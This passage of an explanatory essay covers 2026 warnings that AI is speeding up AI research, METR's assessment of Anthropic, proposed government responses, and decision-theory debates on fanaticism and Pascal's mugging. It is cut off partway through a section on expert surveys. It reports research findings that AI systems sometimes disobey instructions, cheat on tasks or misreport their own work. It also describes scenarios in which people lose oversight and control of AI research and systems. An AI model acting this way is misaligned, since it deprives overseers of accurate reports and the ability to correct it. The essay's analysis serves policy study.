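# Small Probabilities of Catastrophe and Government Responses to AI Acceleration Warnings

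## What does a warning of AI acceleration ask a government to decide?

Automated AI research means using AI systems to write the code, run the experiments and, eventually, choose which experiments are worth running in order to build better AI systems. Leading AI companies already do a lot of it. The fear is that better systems will speed up research, which will produce better systems sooner, until the people who check the results can't keep up. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

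An AI acceleration warning is a report that AI systems are speeding up AI research enough to call for a government response. In the autumn of 2026, a large group of scientists, an outside evaluator and an AI company issued such warnings. A government that takes one seriously has to decide how intrusive its response should be, from required reporting to a halt. It has to decide even though the worst outcome would be permanent but may be extremely unlikely, and companies hold most of the evidence and have commercial reasons not to share it.

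### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers set out the warning at length in Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on modern neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, noted that the researchers wrote in a personal capacity. Some of them have unusually good access to the evidence and also a financial interest in how governments respond.

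Chan and colleagues begin with evidence from inside AI companies. By Anthropic's own count, AI systems wrote a low single-digit share of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, though lines of code are a loose proxy for research progress. The company also reports that the share of research work the systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The best systems now finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Chan and colleagues tentatively extend that trend, which would reach projects of several months by mid-2028. They also report that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport their own work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

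Chan and colleagues estimate how much research labor expert-level AI systems could add. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day, and a system working on a research task for up to eight hours produces about 500,000. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could supply roughly 20 million researcher-days every day, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million given the uncertainty in the inputs. Frontier companies, by comparison, employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, but nobody knows whether that is true.

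A bigger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Economists of innovation have a standard equation for this tug-of-war, and the paper borrows it. Write A for the quality of AI software and E for research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, labour grows in proportion to software quality, so E can be replaced by a multiple of A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement therefore speeds up the next if the ratio λ/β, called r, is above 1, and progress slows if r is below 1.

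Historical data on three subfields of AI give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

That number has been widely repeated, but it is less certain than it looks. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r extends below 1 (0.73 to 2.09 in one, 0.38 to 2.71 in the other), so the same data are also consistent with an acceleration that dies out. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so some of the gains that the equation attributes to software may have come from hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The calculation also starts from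 full automation, which hasn't happened.

Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that the authors admit. Another is the supply of computing power and data. Limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do. The supply of data varies by field, since coding and mathematics offer fast, checkable feedback that systems can learn from, while biology mostly doesn't. The other two frictions are research tasks that resist automation, on which the authors have no direct data, and slow processes such as training runs, which can take three months or more. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes the authors' position as "far from certain".

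Chan and colleagues fear several outcomes if AI acceleration happens. Threats could arrive faster than defences, since a designed virus spreads by itself while a vaccine needs factories and clinics. People could lose oversight of the research and then control of the systems, which at the extreme could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. A company or state with a modest lead could turn it into a decisive one and escape the usual checks on power. Chan and colleagues attach no probability to any of these outcomes, but argue that action is urgent because the stakes are high and the outcomes are a real possibility.

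Their requests to governments come in rough order of intrusion, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the research organisation where Chan works, puts them most plainly:

- **Reporting.** Companies would tell governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI systems do, how fast capabilities are rising, how they divide research spending, and where AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions.
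- **Embedded auditors.** Independent staff would work inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants.
- **A speed limit.** The state would limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period.
- **A shutdown option.** Governments would monitor high-stakes experiments and build, in advance, the means to stop them.

The paper mostly recommends preparation. It says governments should have a way to slow AI development and decide whether to use it as evidence comes in, because normal policymaking would be too slow once AI was speeding up its own development. It also warns that a badly designed mechanism would let a government slow every company except its favourite.

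### Is the loop already running?

Two weeks before that paper came out, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to put a number on the loop as it stands. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in human labour or computing power. In their model it happens when three quantities multiply to more than 1:

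1. The return on research effort. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so this is about 1.
2. The proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores. Almost no direct evidence exists for this one.
3. The response of capabilities to better algorithms, which is about 6.5 on the same scale.

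So the unknown in the middle has to exceed 1/6.5, which means one more point on the index must make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then check roughly whether AI has reached that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic engineers who answered a survey in 2026 thought that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, short of the 15% that the model requires, and Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Reaching 15% a point would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. They expect the return per point to keep rising, though, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues cite the same line of work and agree that the threshold has not been reached,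 so the two papers agree more than their tone suggests.

Anthropic has been asking itself an easier question, which is whether it has reached the early-warning threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for reaching it. The company must observe or expect improvement in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation, rather than extra computing power or some other input, must also be a plausible cause. Progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining, so Anthropic could answer yes to its question even if Cunningham and colleagues answer no to theirs.

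For most of 2026, Anthropic found that its models fell short of the threshold. In May the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In July Anthropic again found that a new model, Claude Opus 5, fell short. The company then invited METR in for eleven weeks, from August to the end of October, and gave it access to staff and to unreleased models' scores.

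METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The benchmark trend alone gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

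Anthropic changed its answer five days later. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and said in an amended filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day before the filing, Anthropic had judged in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The earlier finding of no sustained twofold acceleration is therefore out of date for the company, though it still stands for the released model.

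A regulator should treat the doubling as fairly good evidence of speed but weak evidence of a runaway loop. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two of METR's less quoted results. The speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR counts models from all developers, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the trend. Staff using the best internal model put their productivity gain at around twelvefold, but METR treated that figure as very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers for now and makes few fully autonomous contributions.

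The larger problem is that outsiders can't check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the cause of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may well be right, but a government is then left relying on METR's judgement. Even full access might not settle the question. In *When AI Builds AI*, researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say that extreme scenarios may be difficult either to detect or to rule out in advance.

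### What governments have done so far

Governments have mostly asked AI companies for documentation. California passed a transparency law for frontier AI in 2025, New York passed its RAISE Act, and the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Chan and colleagues think current reporting frameworks leave a gap where AI would be speeding up its own development, because they either fail to cover a company's internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators it must report. An intelligence explosion could be some way along before any of these rules required anyone to report it.

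According to ETV Bharat, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and Trump disagreed when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. On 30 November Amodei asked for a law. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, says he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, with an exemption for safety work, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, objected that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would be in control.

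### The terms of the decision

Reporting rules impose a small enough burden that a government can adopt them without much theory. A cap on research imposes a large one, and to justify or reject it a government has to weigh a certain loss against an uncertain catastrophe. The usual tool is expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 1% chance of 500 deaths has the same expected value as five certain deaths, so a decision-maker who follows expected value treats the two alike.

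An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if the survivors recovered. Most of the harms that Chan and colleagues describe, such as mass job losses or attacks on infrastructure, would not count either.

The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if the government does not escalate, and the risk reduction is the amount by which a response lowers it. People who argue about AI tend to quote something like the baseline risk, but the case for any particular policy depends on the risk reduction, which can be far smaller.

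Governments compare a reduction in risk with its cost in dollars by using the value of a statistical life, the amount they treat as worth spending to prevent one expected death. The figure applies to small reductions in risk spread over many people. For example, a safety rule that lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million people prevents ten expected deaths. At $13 million per expected death prevented, a government would treat the rule as worth up to $130 million.

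### An invented case

Suppose a government receives an AI acceleration warning and considers a single escalation, a six-month cap on automated AI research. The case and all its numbers are invented. The numbers are not estimates of the real risk, and experts' own probabilities of catastrophe vary widely.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cap | $300 billion | assumed |
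| Value of a statistical life | $13 million | assumed |
| Cost in statistical lives | about 23,000 | $300 billion ÷ $13 million |
| Probability that the warning is true | 10% | assumed |
| Probability that a true warning leads to existential catastrophe | 4% | assumed |
| Baseline risk | 0.4% | 10% × 4% |
| Share of the baseline risk that the cap averts | 2% | assumed |
| Risk reduction | 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500 | 0.4% × 2% |

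Here, the warning is "true" only if the research loop is about to sustain itself. A doubling of one company's pace, which METR thinks has probably happened, would not make it true. If the warning is false, the risk in this case is set to zero, though AI could still cause a catastrophe by some slower route that a six-month cap wouldn't affect.

The 2% figure is low because research resumes when the six-month cap ends. The cap gives one country time to improve safeguards while others continue their research. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The figure should be much higher if half a year of safety work would be decisive, and lower if rivals would simply catch up.

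The three probabilities are multiplied together, so an error in any of them changes the result by the same factor. If the warning has a 1% chance of being true rather than 10%, the risk reduction falls to 1 in 125,000. The evidence on acceleration is far too weak to rule out a mistake of that size in either direction.

Suppose 12,500 governments each face this decision in separate worlds. Catastrophe strikes 50 of those worlds if no government imposes the cap, and 49 if they all do. With the cap, every government pays the $300 billion, and none can tell afterwards whether its world was the one the cap saved.

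The table omits the size of the loss, which the government needs to calculate expected value. That size depends on whether the government counts only people now alive or also everyone who might have lived later. Including future people can make the loss so large that almost any probability of it gives a large expected loss. This reasoning leads to fanaticism, the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure loss if the stakes are large enough.

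## Why can a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweigh everything else?

To finish the calculation, the government in the invented case has to estimate how large a loss extinction would be. One common method is to count the people who would never live. If each century has 10 billion people and humanity would otherwise last another billion years, roughly as long as Earth should stay habitable, extinction would prevent 10^17 (a hundred million billion) lives.

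The cap's cost equals the value of about 23,000 statistical lives. Dividing 23,000 by the 10^17 lives at stake gives a break-even risk reduction of about 1 in 4 trillion, the smallest reduction that makes the cap worth its cost. In the invented case, the cap lowers the risk by 1 in 12,500, so in expectation it saves 8 trillion lives, about 350 million times the number needed to justify its cost.

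With a margin that wide, the probabilities and the price hardly matter. The case assumes a 10% probability that the warning is true, but a government that followed expected value would still impose the cap if the probability were 1 in 3 billion. At $13 million a life, the calculation would justify paying up to about $100 quintillion for the cap, nearly a million times the world's yearly output. Nobody has that much money, and the value of a statistical life makes no sense at such a scale, but nothing in the calculation shows where the price becomes too high.

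The 10^17 figure is the most obvious one to dispute. As Tarsney (2026) explains in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, the philosopher David Thorstad and others point out that humanity could escape extinction this century and still die out in the next. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, humanity lasts another 100 centuries on average, and escaping extinction now saves about 10^12 lives.

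In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across the stars could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives in digital form.

| Assumed future | Lives lost to extinction | Break-even risk reduction for the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk of extinction in every century | 10^12 | 1 in 43 million |
| A billion years on Earth | 10^17 | 1 in 4 trillion |
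| Digital lives across the stars | 10^52 | 1 in 4 × 10^47 |

The cap achieves 1 in 12,500, so it passes in every row. A government can't avoid this result by calling the larger futures unlikely. If it thinks there is a 0.1% chance that humanity gets through a dangerous period and then lasts the full billion years, that adds 10^14 expected lives, a hundred times the figure in the first row. Uncertainty about the number of future lives also raises the total. Someone who thinks 10^17 is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low should use the average of 10^16 and 10^18, which is about 5 × 10^17.

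### Pascal's mugging

The same arithmetic gives absurd results when the claim is silly. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about AI risk, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill a number of people so large that it needs special notation. Even a far smaller number in that notation is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, more than seven trillion layers tall.

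Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of eternal life makes it worth believing in God. Yudkowsky thought the wager was easy to dismiss because for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it, and the infinite rewards and punishments cancel out. The mugger's threat is finite, so there is no reason to expect the opposing possibilities to cancel exactly.

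Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that assigns a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. Such an AI would give the mugger's story a tiny probability. But a short description can name a gigantic number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. In Yudkowsky's example, the probability is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1, and multiplying the mugger's number by it barely changes that number. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

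*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the puzzle into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for many times its contents the next day. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, and Pascal replies that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less believable than a promise of 100.

That defence works as long as the probability falls at least as fast as the offer rises. The mugger gets round it by claiming magic powers and asking how likely it is that he will keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days and lose only one.

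Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to give a single probability for promises of every size. A government that fixes the chance of extinction and then lets advocates raise the number of future lives is in a similar position. To keep the expected loss from growing with each revision, it would have to lower the probability of each future at least in proportion to its size. Few people think a future with 10^52 lives is 10^35 times less likely than one with 10^17.

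*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is preparing a plague, and that the brewery supplying his beer also makes the only vaccine. The stranger says the brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal's descendant must buy him a pint. Pascal's descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, or one in a quadrillion overall. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, but even then the pint saves an expected tenth of a life.

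The stranger then warns him that every choice, even which shop to drive to, slightly changes the probability of extinction, and that these changes would always outweigh everything else he cares about. He objects that the tiny risks on each side must balance out. The stranger replies that they are very unlikely to balance exactly, and that any difference is enough to decide the choice. A government that followed the same reasoning would have to decide even minor policies, such as parking rules, by their effect on the probability of extinction.

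### What fanaticism means exactly

In a 2023 paper, Tarsney precisely states the principle that leads to the mugging, with separate versions for gains and losses. It starts with any two outcomes, one good and one bad, and any probability above zero.

- For gains, there is always some prize so good that a decision-maker must give up the good outcome for certain in return for that tiny probability of the prize, with the bad outcome otherwise.
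- For losses, there is always some catastrophe so terrible that a decision-maker must accept the bad outcome for certain to avoid that tiny probability of the catastrophe, even if the good outcome would otherwise follow.

Fanaticism combines a claim about gains with a claim about losses, though a person could accept one without the other. AI acceleration warnings mostly involve the claim about losses. It implies, for example, that some possible catastrophe is so bad that a government must choose a worldwide depression caused by a ban on AI research over decades of growth that is safe except for a one-in-a-trillion chance of that catastrophe. Many people find this claim easier to accept, perhaps because it sounds like caution.

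Neither half specifies how large the stakes must be. A fanatic could therefore reject the cap by arguing that extinction is not bad enough at the given odds. The government also needs a count like the 10^17 to justify a policy on the basis of fanaticism.

Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Standard decision theory also allows a person to maximise the expectation of some other scale, such as the square root of the number of lives saved. A scale that levels off (bounded utility) avoids fanaticism.

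### The arguments for it

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) is the fullest attempt to defend this principle. It starts with a choice between two charities. One will use $2,000 to buy bednets and prevent one death from malaria for certain. The other researches computers made of positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future, and the donation has some tiny probability of making possible an endless number of happy lives. Most people choose the bednets, however good the distant future might be. Wilkinson argues that anyone who always does so faces worse problems than a fanatic does.

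The spectrum argument reaches fanaticism through many small trades. Suppose one policy saves a million lives for certain, and a second has a 99.9999% chance of saving vastly more people but otherwise saves nobody. The second looks better. A third policy, which cuts the probability by another one part in a million and again enormously raises the number of lives saved, looks better still. After about 29 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 4 trillion. If every trade is an improvement, and if "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the final long shot is better than saving a million people for certain.

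Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to refuse one of these trades, and so must hold that no number of extra lives can make up for losing one part in a million of the probability. That is hard to believe, but the argument works only if the cuts stay the same size. In the forum discussion of his paper, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, Wilkinson points out that if the cuts could shrink, the probability might fall from 1 to 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on without ever dropping below a half. A critic can accept every trade of that kind without becoming a fanatic. Tarsney's book concludes that the argument mostly weakens the intuitive case against fanaticism, since the critics are now committed to something strange too.

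The argument that Tarsney considers strongest starts from each person's prospects. Its main premise, which he calls Anteriority, is that two policies are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same kinds of life. Take a rich world and a poor world, and suppose that adding enough happy people to the poor world would make it better than the rich one. The argument then has four steps:

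1. Set up a lottery with 1,000 equally likely results. Each result is the poor world plus a different group of happy people, large enough to make that result better than the rich world.
2. Every result is better than the rich world, so the lottery is better than having the rich world for certain.
3. Each of the extra people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing. Rearrange the lottery so that all 1,000 groups exist together in one result, and none of them exists in the other 999. Each person's chance is still 1 in 1,000, so the new lottery is as good as the old one.
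4. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a huge happy population, with the poor world otherwise, is therefore better than the rich world for certain.

The same steps work with a million or a trillion results, and they lead to fanaticism about gains. The argument for losses starts with the rich world and adds groups of miserable people until each result is worse than the poor world.

Tarsney rejects Anteriority, using a counterexample about extinction. A black hole will destroy Earth in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build only one of two designs of escape ship. Each design works only if a particular theory of physics is true, and the two theories are equally likely. If the first theory is true, the universe also contains millions of other civilisations. If the second is true, humanity is alone. Everyone has the same chance of survival with either ship, so Anteriority implies that the two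 are equally good. But building the first ship creates a 50% chance that nobody is left in the universe, whereas building the second ensures that someone survives whichever theory is true. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer the second ship, and even to pay extra for it.

If he is right, people may care about how the world as a whole turns out, as well as about each person's chances. They may want to raise the probability that the world ends up good enough, and fanaticism would override that goal. But the example depends on a strange link between physics and the number of alien civilisations, and a defender of Anteriority can reply that intuitions about such cases are poor evidence.

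Wilkinson raises two further problems for people who reject fanaticism, and these matter more in practice. Someone who would give up saving one life for certain to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000 should presumably make the same choice when both numbers of lives are a billion times larger. People who reject fanaticism must either give up that consistency or become extremely sensitive to small differences in probability. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, such sensitivity means that at some point a very slight drop in probability would turn a long shot from an excellent option into one that no payoff could make worthwhile. A decision-maker near that point would need probabilities of unlimited precision, but in the invented case any input could quite possibly be wrong by a factor of ten.

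Wilkinson's last objection starts from our uncertainty about how well people lived in ancient India. Nothing a government does now can change those lives, but they are part of the total value of the world, so uncertainty about them adds to the uncertainty about the total. Wilkinson shows that with the right sort of uncertainty, a long shot can stochastically dominate a safe option, which means it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total value and a better chance of reaching some. This is a very weak test for being the better option, and an opponent of fanaticism who accepts it must choose the long shot. Yet they also know that if historians settled every question about ancient India, they would go back to the safe option, whatever the historians found. It seems irrational to make a choice that one is certain to regret on learning more.

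One participant in the forum discussion objected that this last step assumes too much. If utility levels off, adding the same amount to both options can change which one is better, so an opponent of fanaticism need not go back to the safe option in every case. Wilkinson replied, "So much the worse for that utility function". Wilkinson takes it as obvious that distant events we can't affect should not influence the decision. A supporter of bounded utility has to deny that, or measure only the difference a choice makes.

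Wilkinson would accept Pascal's wager when the stakes are moral, but he hopes a fanatic could refuse the mugger, who adjusts his offer to exploit the fanatic's rule. He concedes that he has not worked out how a fanatic could do so.

### The arguments against it

Many people think that the examples alone refute fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, describes a utopia and a better "Mega Utopia". However good the utopia is, a fanatic must give it up for any chance of a sufficiently better Mega Utopia. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* treats cases like this as an apparent counterexample to expected value and looks for a more moderate theory. Wilkinson shares the intuition but doesn't think it settles the matter, because every alternative also has unattractive results.

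A more principled objection uses the St. Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century puzzle. Someone flips a coin until it lands tails, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before but half as likely, so each adds $1 to the expected winnings. There are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected winnings are infinite. A player who followed expected value would pay any finite price to play, even though every possible prize is finite.

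The usual answer is that money matters less to people as they get richer. That answer fails if the prizes are measured in something whose value has no limit, and Tarsney shows that a fanatic can always build such a game. The game starts with a poor outcome and a slightly better one, which is the first prize. Fanaticism implies that some second prize is so good that a 1 in 4 chance of it, with the poor outcome otherwise, is better than the first prize for certain. Some third prize is so good that a 1 in 8 chance of it is better than the second prize for certain, and so on.

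Suppose a gamble awards the first prize if the coin first lands tails on the first flip, the second prize if it first lands tails on the second, and so on. The fanatic must prefer this gamble to every one of its prizes, so whichever prize they win, they will wish they had the gamble back.

Tarsney uses that regret to construct a money pump, a series of choices that leaves someone worse off than another series they could have chosen. Suppose a blue coin decides between two gambles:

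- The rich gamble pays the third prize if tails comes on the first flip, the fourth if it comes on the second, and so on.
- The middling gamble always pays one prize lower on the ladder.

The rich gamble gives a better prize than the middling gamble however the coin falls. But anyone who picks it will see their prize and can then swap it for a new gamble on a green coin, which starts at the first prize, one step below the middling gamble. The fanatic prefers the green gamble to any single prize, so they will always swap. Knowing this in advance, they see that picking the rich gamble would leave them with the green one, so they pick the middling gamble, which is better than the green one. They are then certain to end up worse off than if they had picked the rich gamble and kept their prize.

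A similar problem arises for losses. Given a series of worse and worse catastrophes, the fanatic would rather suffer any one of them for certain than face the gamble among them.

Defenders of fanaticism have two replies. The first is that fanatics could make a plan at the start and stick to it, refusing the swap even when they want it. Tarsney doubts that a past decision has that authority over someone whose present preferences are perfectly rational. The second is that fanatics could admit they will sometimes do worse than they could have, and blame this on the situation's infinitely many possible results. Tarsney thinks this is their best option, though an unwelcome one. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why I'm a fanatic* similarly concedes that fanatics are more prone to such choices, but says every theory has to give up something.

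The money pump is good evidence against fanaticism as a rule for all possible choices. It is much weaker evidence against using expected value for the six-month cap, because the pump works only with an endless series of ever-larger prizes, and nobody will ever offer a government such a series.

### When the premises collide

Infinite cases also cause trouble for the best argument for fanaticism. Its premises include Anteriority and the principle that one lottery is better than another if every possible result of the first is better than every possible result of the second. These two premises contradict each other when there are infinitely many possible results.

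Imagine an infinite series of possible worlds with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a lottery that adds groups of people to the same starting population. The first group is happy in the first world and miserable in every later one. The second group doesn't exist in the first world, is happy in the second, and is miserable in every later one. It is large enough that its happiness in the second world outweighs the first group's misery there. Each later group follows the same pattern, first existing in the next world and being large enough that its happiness there outweighs the misery of all the earlier groups. Every world is therefore better than the starting population alone.

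A second lottery then swaps happiness and misery, with groups large enough that every world is worse than the starting population. Everybody has the same chances in both lotteries. The first group, for example, has a 1/2 chance of happiness and a 1/2 chance of misery in each. The lotteries are therefore equally good by Anteriority. But every result of the first is better than every result of the second, so the first must be better by the other premise.

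Fanatics can restrict Anteriority, one of their premises, to lotteries with finitely many results. The argument for fanaticism needs only these lotteries, and many principles that hold in finite cases fail in infinite ones. Tarsney objects that the reasons for believing Anteriority have nothing to do with how many results a lottery has. If it fails in infinite cases, those reasons are probably flawed too. *Why I'm a fanatic* raises the same objection to restricting other principles that fanatics rely on. I don't think a government should expect this dispute to be settled soon, because it depends on whether an exception for infinity is a sensible refinement or an excuse.

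### What Tarsney's middle position leaves open

Tarsney argues that the opposite of fanaticism, which a government might adopt instead, also fails. Under this rule, a large enough sure benefit always beats a small enough change in the probability of catastrophe.

Real decisions rarely involve a choice between perfect safety and a tiny risk. In the invented case the baseline risk is 0.4% and the cap lowers it to 0.392%. To avoid fanaticism in practice, the opposite rule has to cover small changes to risks that already exist, and Tarsney proves that any such rule leads in a circle. A toy version uses three equally likely worlds and a government that always accepts a gain of one unit in every world, even if it means losing three units in one of them:

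| Policy | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| A again | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The government prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, so its preferences form a cycle. With a cutoff of one in a trillion, the cycle has a trillion steps, so nobody could exploit it easily. Tarsney still considers inconsistent rankings too serious a flaw to accept.

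He calls his position Constrained Permissivism. On this view, full fanaticism is irrational, and so is always ignoring small changes in probability, but a range of attitudes between them is permissible. A government may use a scale on which each further increase in a catastrophe's size counts for less, and may choose where the scale levels off. It may also leave its preferences partly unsettled, following expected value for now without committing to follow it however high the stakes.

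The government has to be consistent over time. Suppose it has no settled preference between the $300 billion cap and a large programme of embedded auditors, and turns down the cap to keep the auditors available. If the same cap is later offered at $350 billion and the evidence hasn't changed, the government should choose the auditors. Otherwise it will pay $50 billion more for a policy it already turned down.

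Tarsney then narrows the range with an argument close to Wilkinson's about ancient India. If a decision-maker is uncertain enough about the value of things they can't affect, a long shot can beat a sure benefit by stochastic dominance alone, a test he thinks every reasonable theory must accept. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the long shot's probability of success exceeds the sure benefit divided by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of that uncertain value. He estimates that uncertainty about past lives on Earth alone amounts to at least billions of human lives.

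With a spread of one billion, the cap would need to reduce risk by at least 1 in 43,000. It reduces risk by 1 in 12,500, so on these numbers a government could not reasonably refuse it. But if the warning has a 1% chance of being true rather than 10%, the risk reduction is 1 in 125,000 and the cap falls short. It also falls short if surviving this century gives only a 1% chance of the billion-year future. Counting the welfare of every animal that has ever lived would widen the spread enormously, and the cap would meet the threshold again.

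All of this assumes a government that adds up the welfare of every being, past and future, weighted equally. A government that answers to living voters can reject that assumption. It can then choose from the whole range that Tarsney allows, and may accept or refuse the cap without being irrational.

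## Are the probabilities behind these warnings really tiny?

Many people who want governments to act on AI think the puzzles about fanaticism don't apply to their case. In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his word. AI researchers often put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and taking a 10% risk seriously doesn't require an unusual decision theory.

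The usual estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are nowhere near tiny. But they are much less reliable than their popularity suggests, and they describe the baseline risk rather than how much a government response would reduce it.

### What experts estimate

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they predate most of the evidence on acceleration. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

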